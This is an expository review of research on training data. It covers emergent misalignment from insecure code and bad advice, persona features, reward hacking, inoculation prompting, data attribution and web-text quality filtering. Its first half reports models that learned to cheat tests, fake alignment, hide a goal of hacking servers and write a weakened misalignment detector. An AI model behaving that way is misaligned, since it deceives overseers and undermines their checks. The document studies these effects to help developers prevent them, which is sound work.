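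Betley and colleagues ran two controls. In one, the answers contained secure code. In the other, the answers contained the same insecure code, but each user had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control produced broad misalignment on the standard questions, so the insecure code alone is not enough to cause it. Betley and colleagues suggested that the request matters because it explains the code without any bad intention on the assistant's part.

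Dubiński and colleagues repeated the teaching control with GPT-4.1 and again found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. But when they framed the same questions as material for a class, 7.1 per cent of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same framing. In GPT-4o, the model that Betley and colleagues first studied, the rate was only 0.3 per cent, so the original result holds up well for that model.

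### Why the damage spreads

According to the best-developed explanation, a model learns during pretraining to continue text by or about many kinds of people, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad answers can then strengthen a malicious persona, because such a persona would be more likely to write them. That persona can also affect the model's answers on other subjects, such as politics and money.

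Suppose the model starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 that the assistant is malicious. A malicious assistant would put a flaw in half its programs, and a helpful one in a twentieth. Each flawed program then multiplies the odds of malice by ten, so after three, the assistant is about as likely to be malicious as helpful. If the user had asked for flawed code to use in a class, both kinds of assistant would supply it, and the odds would not change. These numbers are invented, and fine-tuning does not literally perform this calculation. But fine-tuning favours any change that makes the example answers more probable, and strengthening a malicious character is one such change.

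In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for these characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features, and compared 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning on bad examples. One feature that became more active, which they called the toxic persona feature, responds most strongly in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters. When they artificially increased it in the original GPT-4o, the model gave misaligned answers, and when they reduced it in the fine-tuned models, misalignment fell. Because the researchers changed the feature directly, this is stronger evidence than a correlation that the feature contributes to misalignment.

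In their other experiments, wrong advice about health, law, careers or car maintenance also caused broad misalignment, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly more than absurdly wrong advice. When asked for ten quick ways to get money, a model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so it is not just safety training wearing off.

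Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The model became broadly misaligned, even though a reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written answer. This suggests that the model could already play a malicious character and that training only had to make it more likely to do so. The model sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona in the reasoning it wrote before answering.

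The change involves more than a single evil persona. Several of the most influential features related to sarcasm, and different training data led to different faults. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to talk about wanting control or to violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. Domingues and colleagues also found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which bad behaviours they showed. They consider the cause unsettled. Some researchers stress the intention the examples imply, and others stress properties of the training process. These accounts rest on different models and data, so they are hard to test against one another.

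### From cheating on tests to sabotage

An AI company would not deliberately train a product on 6,000 insecure programs, but companies do train models on programming tasks where cheating sometimes improves the model's score, as Composer's broken tool calls did. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of whether learning this kind of reward hacking can also make a model behave badly in other situations.

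The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an experiment in which researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its reward, then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imaginary criminals and pretend to be aligned, although nobody had trained it to deceive or sabotage. When a user asked about its goals, its private reasoning gave hacking Anthropic's servers as its goal, but it told the user a made-up, harmless one. When researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

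Wang and colleagues found a milder effect in a model trained to cheat on real coding tasks. It scored zero on their test of broad misalignment, but it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, and its toxic persona feature became more active. The two studies differ in their models, training and tests, so they do not show how much misalignment an ordinary amount of cheating would cause. The hints in Anthropic's experiment made cheating far easier to learn.

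MacDiarmid and colleagues considered three remedies. The most direct is to prevent the cheating, but The Decoder reports that blocking every way to cheat is technically difficult. The second is ordinary safety training with human feedback. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of the original misalignment remained on some tests where the model worked as an agent, so a developer who tested only conversations would have missed the problem.

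The third remedy is to tell the model during training that cheating is allowed. This reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, although the model still learned to cheat. Strict warnings against cheating made misalignment worse. The persona account would predict both results, since a model that cheats after a warning is behaving like someone who defies instructions, while one that cheats with permission is not. Anthropic says it already gives Claude this kind of permission during training, in case some cheating goes undetected.

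### Mixing in good examples

A developer who does not know which examples are bad may hope that good ones will outweigh them. Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad examples in a set of 6,000. Their tests detected misalignment only when insecure code made up at least 75 per cent of the set, or when bad health advice made up at least 25 per cent.

Dubiński and colleagues found that such tests can miss most of the damage. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of the insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the eight standard questions, first with no system prompt and then with one that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

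| Insecure code in the mix | GPT-4o, standard | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, standard | GPT-4.1, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The researchers call this conditional misalignment. The questions were still about wishes and dinner parties, and only the answer format was related to code. Even a mix with 5 per cent insecure code produced some misaligned answers in this format. Cutting the insecure code from 90 to 20 per cent of the mix barely changed the rate of such answers from GPT-4o.

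Ordinary conversation probably fails to dilute the bad examples because it contains no Python templates, just as clean text fails to dilute a backdoor because it doesn't contain the trigger. A model can fit both parts of the data by behaving well in conversation and badly in anything that looks like code. Unlike a planted backdoor's trigger, this one is unintended, so nobody knows what to test for.

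Good examples that closely resemble the bad ones did not prevent the problem either. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. The fish recipes, which made up 20 per cent of the total, contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but when one question was reworded to mention boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 per cent of the answers were misaligned. The model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, did not fall, so that test did not reveal the problem.

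Adding good examples can even make a model more misaligned. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an open model on examples of reward hacking in which the system prompt said that the only goal was to pass the grading script. Under that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers 7 per cent of the time, about as often as before training. When they added clean examples with a normal system prompt, until only 20 per cent of the examples showed reward hacking, the rate under the grading prompt rose to 16 per cent.

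They think the clean examples taught the model to associate cheating with the grading prompt. When every example is a programming task with that prompt, the model can associate cheating with programming instead and ignore the prompt. Adding programming tasks without the prompt or the cheating leaves the prompt as the only thing that predicts cheating, so the model responds to it on other tasks as well. Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in several small experiments with datasets they had built for the purpose, so nobody yet knows how often it happens in ordinary training. But a developer who checks each dataset separately could approve two that are harmful only in combination.

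### Good examples afterwards

Good examples work much better when they come after the bad ones. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that insecure code had misaligned and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1 per cent. Good health advice reduced them to 0.5 per cent, although it had nothing to do with programming. The model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code, so the unrelated data had mostly suppressed the spread of the behaviour beyond code.

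Dubiński and colleagues tested whether this repair also hides a conditional problem. After training on 10,000 good conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to about 0.1 per cent of the standard questions and 0.41 per cent of those in the Python format. The misaligned answers came mainly from two of the eight questions. The Python rate is about four times the standard rate, but far below the 22.3 per cent that remained when the researchers mixed good and bad examples. This is plausibly because a mixture keeps training the model to write insecure code until the last step, whereas later training on good examples does not.

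This remedy still requires the developer to know that something is wrong, or to finish every training run with reliable data. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers prioritize checking the data used near the end of training. Developers might also detect the problem earlier by measuring the model's internal activity than by asking it questions. In the Wang study, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5 per cent of the examples were bad, while the model still scored zero for misalignment.

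### Telling the model that the behaviour is allowed

The teaching control suggests that developers could also keep the bad answers and change the requests. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on cheating solutions to programming problems, which had the expected test results written directly into the code. They added an instruction to every training prompt asking the model to cheat in this way. When they later prompted the model without that instruction, it wrote genuine solutions much more often than a model trained on the unmodified prompts.

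They tested this method, called inoculation prompting, on four kinds of flawed data. One was a set of math problems in which the user's guess was always right, so a model could learn to agree with users instead of solving the problems. In all four cases, inoculation reduced the unwanted behavior without much loss of the skill the data also taught.

Wichers and colleagues think the method works because training changes a model only where its answers differ from the examples. If the instruction already makes the model cheat, it has little to learn from examples of cheating. Their results support this. Prompts that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training generally prevented more of it afterwards, and irrelevant changes to the prompts had much less effect. But the developer has to know in advance which behaviour to name. The trained model also sometimes became more willing to comply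 with harmful requests, and longer training sometimes weakened the protection.

The bad behaviour can also depend on the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the insecure code with a system prompt describing it as a malicious, evil assistant. The model behaved well without that prompt, but harmless prompts could bring the misalignment back, including one that called the model "a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same prompts had no such effect on models trained on secure code.

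They saw a more extreme case when they trained a model on 90 questions and answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography without naming him, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. When asked its name in the format used for the 90 answers, the model said it was Hitler 31 per cent of the time. The inoculated models were trained with a prompt that asked them to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Most of them almost never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but did so nearly every time the training prompt was present. Some also did so when told never to adopt an unexpected character. The results varied widely between training runs. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and the persona returned only under very similar wording.

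The way the models were tested partly explains why Anthropic got such good results from the same method. MacDiarmid and colleagues tested their models without the inoculation prompt, so the reduction of 75 to 90 per cent does not measure what happens when the prompt, or something like it, appears again. Their model also learned from its own attempts and wrote out its reasoning first, and these differences in training seem to matter.

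Dubiński and colleagues tested both differences by training models to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. Under the inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1 was misaligned 21.6 per cent of the time when it had learned from another model's wrong answers and 11.6 per cent when it had learned from its own. When it had learned from its own, prompts that only resembled the inoculation prompt also no longer had any effect. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, was misaligned 3.1 per cent of the time after training on answers with their reasoning, and 6.3 per cent after training on the same answers without it. The reasoning typically explained that the user wanted a wrong answer, which gives the model an innocent reason to provide one, much as the teaching requests did. These experiments used fine-tuning on fixed examples, so the same comparison in full reinforcement learning is still missing.

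### Working out which examples matter

Removing the harmful examples requires finding them first. Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour. The most reliable method would be to leave out one example, retrain the model and see what changes, but repeating this for each example would take thousands of training runs, so researchers use approximations.

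A common method for estimating which training examples cause the bad behaviour is to compare the direction in which each example moves the model's weights with the direction that makes the behaviour more likely. Suppose a model has only two weights, and raising the first makes misaligned answers more common, while raising the second by the same amount makes them less common to the same degree. The direction that increases misalignment is then (1, −1). An example that moves the weights by (0.3, 0.1) scores 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so removing it should reduce misalignment. One that moves them by (0.1, 0.4) scores 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3, so removing it should increase misalignment. More accurate methods, called influence functions, also account for how the rest of the training data limits changes to the weights.

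Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, used such scores to study emergent misalignment. The researchers, at the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. About 45 per cent of the model's answers to 44 questions were then misaligned. They tried various ways of removing a fifth of the examples and retrained the model 12 times for each.

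| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |

The scores clearly reflected a real difference between examples, since removing equally large sets moved the result in opposite directions. They were also more informative than the ratings from WildGuard, a classifier that rates how harmful a text is. Removing the 20 per cent of examples that WildGuard rated most harmful made no significant difference.

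However, removing the most influential fifth of the examples was a disappointing remedy, because very few examples are enough to cause the effect. Training on a random 5 per cent of the bad advice, or about 295 examples, made the model slightly more misaligned than training on all of it. Removing a fifth still leaves 4,720 examples, 16 times as many. Training on the least influential 5 per cent instead of a random 5 per cent lowered the misalignment rate to about 20 per cent, but did not make the model safe.

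Every example in this dataset was bad, so a developer who recognised the problem would discard all of them. The experiment shows how hard it is to repair such a dataset by removing only its worst examples. Simple rules for choosing those examples may fail. The most influential ones tended to be overconfident and plainly wrong, but these qualities predicted their effect less well than the influence scores did. Scores computed with one model also worked less well for another, so a developer cannot rely on one list of dangerous examples for every model.

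Removal works better when there is good data to keep. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets in which half the examples were bad and half were harmless. They scored each example by its influence on a direction inside the model that represents a trait such as "evil". Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced bad behaviour every time. Scoring by trait helps because the usual method, which measures influence on one particular answer, often picks out examples that merely share words with that answer.

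They also tried a version that checks only how strongly an example activates that direction, which takes a twentieth of the time. It did well when the training data resembled the test questions, but sometimes failed entirely when the bad examples were mathematical mistakes, which do not look evil.

### Filtering ordinary post-training data

A dataset that developers collected in good faith is the more useful test. Kowal and colleagues used OASST1, a public collection of more than 10,000 conversation trees written by volunteers. About 2 to 3 per cent of it is toxic. They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B-Base on the English part and measured how well it followed instructions and how evil its answers were on a scale from 0 to 100.

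| Training data | Instruction following | Evil score |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 38 | about 0.5 |
| All of OASST1 | 67 | about 2.3 |
| Safest 5% by the cheap method | 67 | 0.8 |

In this experiment, the model trained on a selected 5 per cent of the data followed instructions as well as the model trained on all of it, and avoided most of the increase in bad behaviour. But an evil score of 2.3 out of 100 was already low, and the 5 per cent selection was the best of many combinations of method and size, so part of its advantage may be luck. The advantage may also depend on the task, because learning to answer like an assistant seems to take few examples. Removing 95 per cent of the data would probably do more harm when the model is learning a skill that requires a lot of practice.

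In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri studied a problem that researchers had not deliberately created. The company studies the inner workings of AI models. Before preference training, OLMo 2, an earlier model in the same series as Olmo 3, refused certain harmful requests. Afterwards, it complied with them if they included a formatting instruction. For example, the model always refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but it complied 95 per cent of the time when the user added "no more than 50 words".

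The preference data consisted of 378,000 pairs of answers, one accepted and one rejected, written by 20 language models. GPT-4o had graded the answers, and the highest-graded one became the accepted answer. To find the pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri measured how the model's internal activity differed between complying and refusing, then ranked the pairs by how closely they matched this difference. The top-ranked pairs responded to harmful requests, which often included detailed instructions about tone and format. In these pairs, the accepted answer complied and the rejected one refused. GPT-4o had probably given credit for following the instructions.

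They edited the data in three ways and repeated the preference training each time.

| Change to the data | Fall in harmful compliance | Effect on general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% | No noticeable loss in mathematics or instruction following |
| Swap accepted and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% | Small loss in mathematics |
| Remove all pairs involving four of the 20 source models | 84% | No significant loss in mathematics |

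Here too, removing data was better than training on all of it. The 30,000 pairs were only 8 per cent of the dataset. The main drawback was that the model became slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. Swapping the labels reduced harmful compliance more than removing the same pairs did, which suggests that many of them were labelled the wrong way round and were useful for training once corrected. Removing whole sources worked best, but the researchers' four ranking methods each gave a different set of four models as most responsible, so a developer could easily choose a less effective set.

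Ranking the pairs by the model's internal activity was also the cheapest method, at about $30 for the whole dataset, compared with $320 for a method based on weight changes and $500 for having a language model read the pairs. But the two more expensive methods did better when the fewest pairs were removed.

There are other cases besides OLMo 2. Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* reports that preference training on two widely used open datasets, Dolci and Tulu 3, improved models' general performance but made them less resistant to some harmful requests. Dolci contains about 260,000 pairs, and its makers were trying to build the best model they could. A developer looking only at general performance would have had no reason to remove any of the pairs.

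In the OLMo 2 experiment, Xiao and Aranguri had already noticed the odd format in a collection of real conversations, so they could build their ranking around it. They also looked for bad behaviour without a specific target, by grouping test prompts and training pairs that changed the model's internal activity in similar ways. From one group, they found that the model had become more willing to comply with harmful requests in general, but they do not claim that this method alone would have led them to the effect of "no more than 50 words".

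## Web text with and without quality filters

Xiao and Aranguri could rank every example in OLMo 2's preference data, but pretraining text comes from hundreds of billions of web pages, so developers use filters that take little compute to discard most pages before training. With ordinary amounts of training compute, this filtering produces better models. But experiments published in 2026 suggest that a large enough model, trained for long enough, predicts text better when its training data includes every page, even the low-quality ones.

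### How developers filter web pages

Developers first extract the text from each web page's code. They then discard unsuitable pages using simple rules, remove duplicates, and keep the pages that a classifier scores highest. Mohri and colleagues applied five filters to the same random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl to see how much text each would leave.

| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens left |
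|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with at least two common English words, such as "the" or "of" | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Pages without too many duplicated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| English | Pages that a language classifier rates as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass these three rules and several similar ones | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages, without duplicates, that a quality classifier rates highly | 2.1% |

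The strictest filter leaves about 14 million of the 670 million tokens. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained its quality classifier for *DataComp-LM*. The classifier is a very simple program that looks only at words and pairs of words. It was trained on about 400,000 documents, half of them random web pages and half examples of good text, taken from a collection of instructions with answers and from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The filter keeps the 10% of pages that most resemble the good examples.

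### The case for filtering

*DataComp-LM* compares datasets by giving every participant the same pool of 240 trillion tokens and the same training recipe, so any difference between two models comes from the choice of text. One of its main scores averages 22 tests, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 41.0 when Li and colleagues kept the top 10 per cent of pages, 39.8 with the top 15 per cent and 38.7 with the top 20 per cent. The choice of examples used to teach the filter what good text looks like mattered even more, and the score was only 35.7 when those examples were Wikipedia articles.

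Filtering also reduced the computing needed for training. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly from the filtered set, correctly answered 64 per cent of the questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Llama 3 8B answered 66 per cent correctly but took 6.6 times as much computing to train. Adding more sources could lower scores. Replacing a third of a loosely filtered web dataset with text from Wikipedia, books and similar collections raised a model's score from 23.7 to 25.9, but the same change to DCLM-Baseline lowered the score from 31.1 to 29.9.

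Recent work on newer models also supports filtering. In *TBDFILTERING*, Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026) sorted web pages into clusters by subject and style, had a language model rate a sample from each cluster, and kept or discarded whole clusters when the ratings were clear. When the ratings were mixed, they split the cluster and tried again. Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters, each trained on 172 billion tokens, showed an average relative improvement of 1 to 5 per cent over models trained without this step. The gains were uneven. For the largest model and one of the datasets, accuracy on science questions rose from 37.9 to 47.3 per cent, while accuracy on a test of everyday situations fell from 71.1 to 70.7 per cent.

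The "unfiltered" text in that comparison came from FineWeb, C4 and The Pile, which other developers had already cleaned, so the comparison shows only the value of a second filter. *FLUX* (2026) comes closer to testing the first. Its developers trained models of about 530 million parameters on 10.6 billion tokens of text filtered only by web address and language. These models did worse throughout training than models trained on two standard filtered datasets. Discarding bad documents closed the gap but also removed the good lines in them, and a method that kept more of the text did better still.

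None of these studies tested whether a strict filter is still the best choice when training goes on for much longer. *DataComp-LM* could not have tested this, because at each of its five scales the pool holds about 57 times as many tokens as the model trains on, so a filter that keeps 2 per cent always leaves roughly enough text for one pass. A developer with more computing power but the same web text has to repeat the filtered pages or accept worse ones.

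### Looser filters for longer training

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, showed that the best filter depends on how often the training data is repeated. They trained models that match images to captions, using a pool of 128 million pairs and a popular filter that keeps the best-matching tenth. After 128 million training samples, the model trained on the filtered tenth was 7.5 percentage points more accurate than the model trained on the whole pool, averaged over 18 tests. After about 450 million samples, the whole-pool model overtook it. By then the filtered model had seen each of its pairs about 35 times, compared with three or four times for the whole-pool model.

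They describe the avoidable error after n fresh samples as proportional to nᵇ, where b is negative. For the best tenth of the pool, b was −0.18, so doubling the data cuts the avoidable error by 12 per cent. For the pairs ranked between 30 and 40 per cent from the top, b was −0.10, so doubling cuts it by 7 per cent. But b moves closer to zero each time the model repeats the same pairs. After four passes, training on the best tenth again improved the model less than a first pass over the worse pairs would. On one standard test, the best choice under their formula was to keep 10 per cent of the pool for up to 100 million samples, 20 per cent for up to 350 million, and 30 per cent beyond that.

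Language models show the same pattern. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, mixed highly rated web pages with ordinary ones and varied the rating cutoff. Using the top 5 per cent gave the lowest loss until about 5 billion tokens of training, after which the top 10 per cent gave a lower loss. By 30 billion tokens, the loss was 2.33 with the top 10 per cent and 2.80 with the top 1 per cent, which contained only 26 million tokens. They measured loss on the same text that the classifier rating the pages had used as its example of quality.

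In their formula, r passes through a scarce set of pages are worth

1 + r₁(1 − e^(−(r−1)/r₁))

passes through fresh text of the same kind, where r₁ is a constant fitted to the data. If r₁ is 15, for illustration, four passes are worth 3.7, twenty are worth 11.8 and a hundred are worth only 16. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, also warn that heavily filtered datasets will become too small as computing budgets grow.

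A developer can repeat good pages and mix in worse ones. Sedova and colleagues found that training could usefully repeat a scarce set 15 to 20 times if fresh, ordinary text made up the rest. When all the text repeats, the rule of thumb is about four passes. Mixing the two resembles the best-weights solution to the problem of the 100 measurements, in which the analyst keeps the worse source but counts it less.

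### Training on every page

Mohri and colleagues extended the argument to training with no filter at all. They wanted to find the lowest loss a developer could reach on a given dataset with any model size and any number of passes over the data. To keep the experiments manageable, they took the sample of 670 million tokens, made the five filtered versions in the table, and trained models of several sizes on each for progressively longer. They measured the average loss on three collections of fairly clean text: C4, a set of educational web pages, and a set of synthetic texts.

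The unfiltered sample was the worst choice when training used little computing, but the best when it used the most. It eventually beat all five filtered versions for every model trained on it with at least 330 million parameters. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a model with 1 billion parameters trained on the unfiltered text. For a model with 15 million parameters, loss on the unfiltered text was still falling after 100 billion tokens, or about 150 passes through the sample, but showed no sign of catching up with the results from any of the four looser filters.

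The test text was clean, so the model trained on the unfiltered sample did not do better merely because it had learned to predict junk. It even did better than the model trained on text that passed the English filter, so pages that a classifier had rejected as not English somehow helped it predict English. Results on three standard question-answering tests were noisier but showed roughly the same trend.

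Mohri and colleagues also gave the strictest filter 100 million tokens, more than the RefinedWeb filter had left, in case it had lost only because 14 million tokens are too few to train any sizeable model. The unfiltered sample and the looser filters still beat it. But the unfiltered sample was still nearly seven times as large, so part of its advantage may come from repeating each page less often.

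### The projected crossover at 10³⁰ operations

The amount of training needed before unfiltered text gives better results than the RefinedWeb version rises steeply with the size of the sample. For the 1-billion-parameter model, it took about one pass through 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion and ten passes through 10 billion, so a sample 15 times as large required about 150 times as much training. Larger models needed fewer passes. An 80-million-parameter model reached this point on the smallest sample but apparently never would on the largest.

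Mohri and colleagues used models of up to 7 billion parameters to project the crossover for the full pool of 240 trillion tokens. They fixed the number of training tokens per parameter at 600 in one projection and the number of passes at four in the other, and both times the result was near 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times their estimate of about 5 × 10²⁶ for the largest current training runs. Epoch AI, a research institute, gives the same estimate for Grok 4, the largest run it knows of.

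Epoch AI reports that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a 2,000-fold increase would take a little under five years. Mohri and colleagues cite a slower forecast, in which training runs reach 10²⁹ operations by 2030, a tenth of what the crossover requires.

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so 10³⁰ operations could train a model with about 17 trillion parameters on 600 tokens per parameter, or some 40 passes through the pool. With only four passes, the model would need about 170 trillion parameters. The two fitted lines agree well with the measurements, but they extrapolate from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to a pool 24,000 times as large. In the experiments, losses also began to rise again after very many passes, so the two curves might never cross.

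The projection compares unfiltered text only with RefinedWeb, so it doesn't show when developers should drop their filters. For a training run of today's size, the evidence still favours filtering.

### Random strings and shuffled pages

Mohri and colleagues tested how much junk a model can tolerate by adding two kinds to the 670 million tokens. The first was strings of invented words, each three to eight random letters long, which contain no information about language. The second was more web pages with their words shuffled. At the extreme, the shuffled set was eight times the size of the original sample, so only about a tenth of the documents were intact.

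Adding either shuffled pages or random strings harmed the smallest model, and the harm shrank as models grew. After about 11 billion tokens of training, a model with 330 million parameters had a lower loss with almost every mixture containing shuffled pages than with the original sample alone. The only exception was the eight-to-one mixture, whose loss was still falling when training stopped. The random strings generally didn't help, but they had almost no effect on the larger models.

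A shuffled page can be useful because it still shows which words tend to occur together. If a page about France loses its word order, "France" and "Paris" still appear near each other. The experiment shows that adding even badly damaged text can be better than adding none, but not that shuffling itself helps, because the extra pages also covered material that was not in the original sample.

The advantage disappeared on the first token of a document, where a model trained with twice as many shuffled tokens as intact ones did no better than a model trained without the shuffled tokens. With no earlier text, a model cannot detect whether the page is shuffled, so its prediction has to allow for both normal and shuffled openings. A few words later, it can distinguish the two and predict accordingly. The large models apparently tolerate junk text because they learn to recognise it.

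### How a larger model keeps junk apart

Mohri and colleagues support this explanation with a small mathematical model. Suppose a system predicts a list of numbers y from a list of numbers x only by multiplying x by a matrix. The matrix has rank r, which is the number of independent patterns it can represent. The data come from several tasks, some of them junk, and each task follows one pattern plus random noise. The inputs of different tasks never overlap, so the input always shows which task an example belongs to.

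The lowest possible error is then

σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + noise,

where the σ² are the contributions of the patterns, in order from the largest to the smallest. A system of rank r represents the r largest and misses the rest.

Suppose a training set is 20 per cent good examples and 80 per cent junk, with signals of equal strength. If the two patterns are independent, they contribute 0.2 and 0.8. A system of rank 1 can represent only one pattern, and it minimises its error by learning the junk. It then gets the good examples entirely wrong, although it would have learned them perfectly from good examples alone. A system of rank 2 can represent both patterns, so the junk does not make it worse on the good examples. Unlike the single average in the example of the 100 measurements, a rank 2 system can give different answers to different inputs.

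Mohri and colleagues also show that standard training finds the best solution in this setting once the rank is at least the number of tasks. But the result assumes unlimited data, and real web pages do not divide neatly into tasks with separate inputs. The analysis explains how a larger model could avoid harm from junk but not why junk should help, since the good task gains nothing from the others in this setting. The benefit of the shuffled pages must come from information they share with normal text.

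### Text that looks normal and is false

The explanation holds only if the model can recognise bad text. Mohri and colleagues accept that it fails for a page that reads normally but says the capital of France is Copenhagen. Random strings are unusual inputs, and a model can learn about them without changing what it predicts elsewhere. But the false page gives a wrong answer to an ordinary input, so enough pages like it would teach any model, however large, the wrong capital.

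They describe this with a simple voting rule. When the trained model meets a question, each training example votes for its own answer, with a weight that depends on how similar it is to the question. Shuffled pages are unlike the question and have almost no vote. If P is the share of the weighted vote that goes to the right answer, filtering changes it to

P / (P + (1 − P) × w/c),

where w is the fraction of wrong votes that the filter keeps and c the fraction of right votes that it keeps. Filtering helps only if w is smaller than c. Suppose P is 0.9. A filter that keeps half the right votes and a tenth of the wrong ones raises it to 0.98. A very strict filter that keeps a tenth of the wrong votes but only a fiftieth of the right ones lowers it to 0.64.

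The case for training on everything depends on false pages being rare. Mohri and colleagues checked this on a small scale by searching Common Crawl for pages that shared rare keywords with MMLU exam questions. They then had GPT-5 mini judge whether each page supported or refuted the correct answer. The table gives the average number of pages.

| Subject | Support | Refute | Related, but neither | Unrelated |
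|---|---|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 | 13.22 | 7.50 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 | 10.14 | 17.41 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 | 11.07 | 13.40 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 | 14.30 | 11.23 |

Supporting pages outnumbered refuting ones by at least 12 to 1. This is reassuring for textbook facts, but the subjects had rare keywords, and few people have a reason to write falsehoods about them. Popular myths, health scares and political rumours would be a harder test. An attacker can also add false pages on such subjects, as the experiments with planted documents showed.

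### What quality classifiers select

A filter would have to detect falsehood to help with such pages, but the usual classifiers measure something closer to style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in Wikipedia's style without changing their content. Three widely used classifiers, which score pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, all scored the rewritten pages higher on average. At the usual threshold of 3, between 5 and 7 per cent of the pages went from rejected to accepted, depending on the classifier. The same bias would presumably raise the scores of false pages that are well written.

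The training labels, which come from a larger language model, are partly to blame. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked people to score 100 pages by the same criteria, and the human scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. The researchers had chosen pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary pages.

In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) used classifiers of this kind to select web text with increasing strictness, and trained models of 350 million parameters on each selection. They always kept enough text to avoid repeating any during training. As the selection got stricter, accuracy on a science test generally rose, but loss on the high-quality text used to train the classifier usually fell at first and then rose. For two of the collections used as examples of quality, a model trained on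 strictly filtered text predicted the collection worse than a model trained on unfiltered text.

A quality classifier ranks each kind of page by how common it is in a collection of good text divided by how common it is on the web. Suppose one kind makes up 4 per cent of both, and another makes up 2 per cent of the good collection and 0.5 per cent of the web. The classifier ranks the second kind higher, with a ratio of 4 against 1, although the first is twice as common in the good collection. A strict filter therefore selects pages that are unlike the rest of the web, and the model learns little about the more ordinary part of the good collection.

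That part was less useful for the tests, so the distortion raised scores. In one experiment, Nait Saada and colleagues built a large high-quality set and compared training on it with training on web pages that a classifier had selected to resemble it. Accuracy was 50.1 per cent with the high-quality set and 53.8 per cent with the selected pages. They conclude that these filters are useful mainly because they remove bad pages, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that bad pages help. But their models never repeated text, and unfiltered text gives better results only when a model has trained on the data many times or is large for the amount of data.

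*An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, an earlier study, found that very aggressive filtering made a GPT-like model worse on a wide range of tasks. It suggests that the filter's score is only a proxy for quality, so selecting too strongly for it makes results worse, as happens when a model is optimized too strongly against a reward model.

### Prediction loss and the designers' wishes

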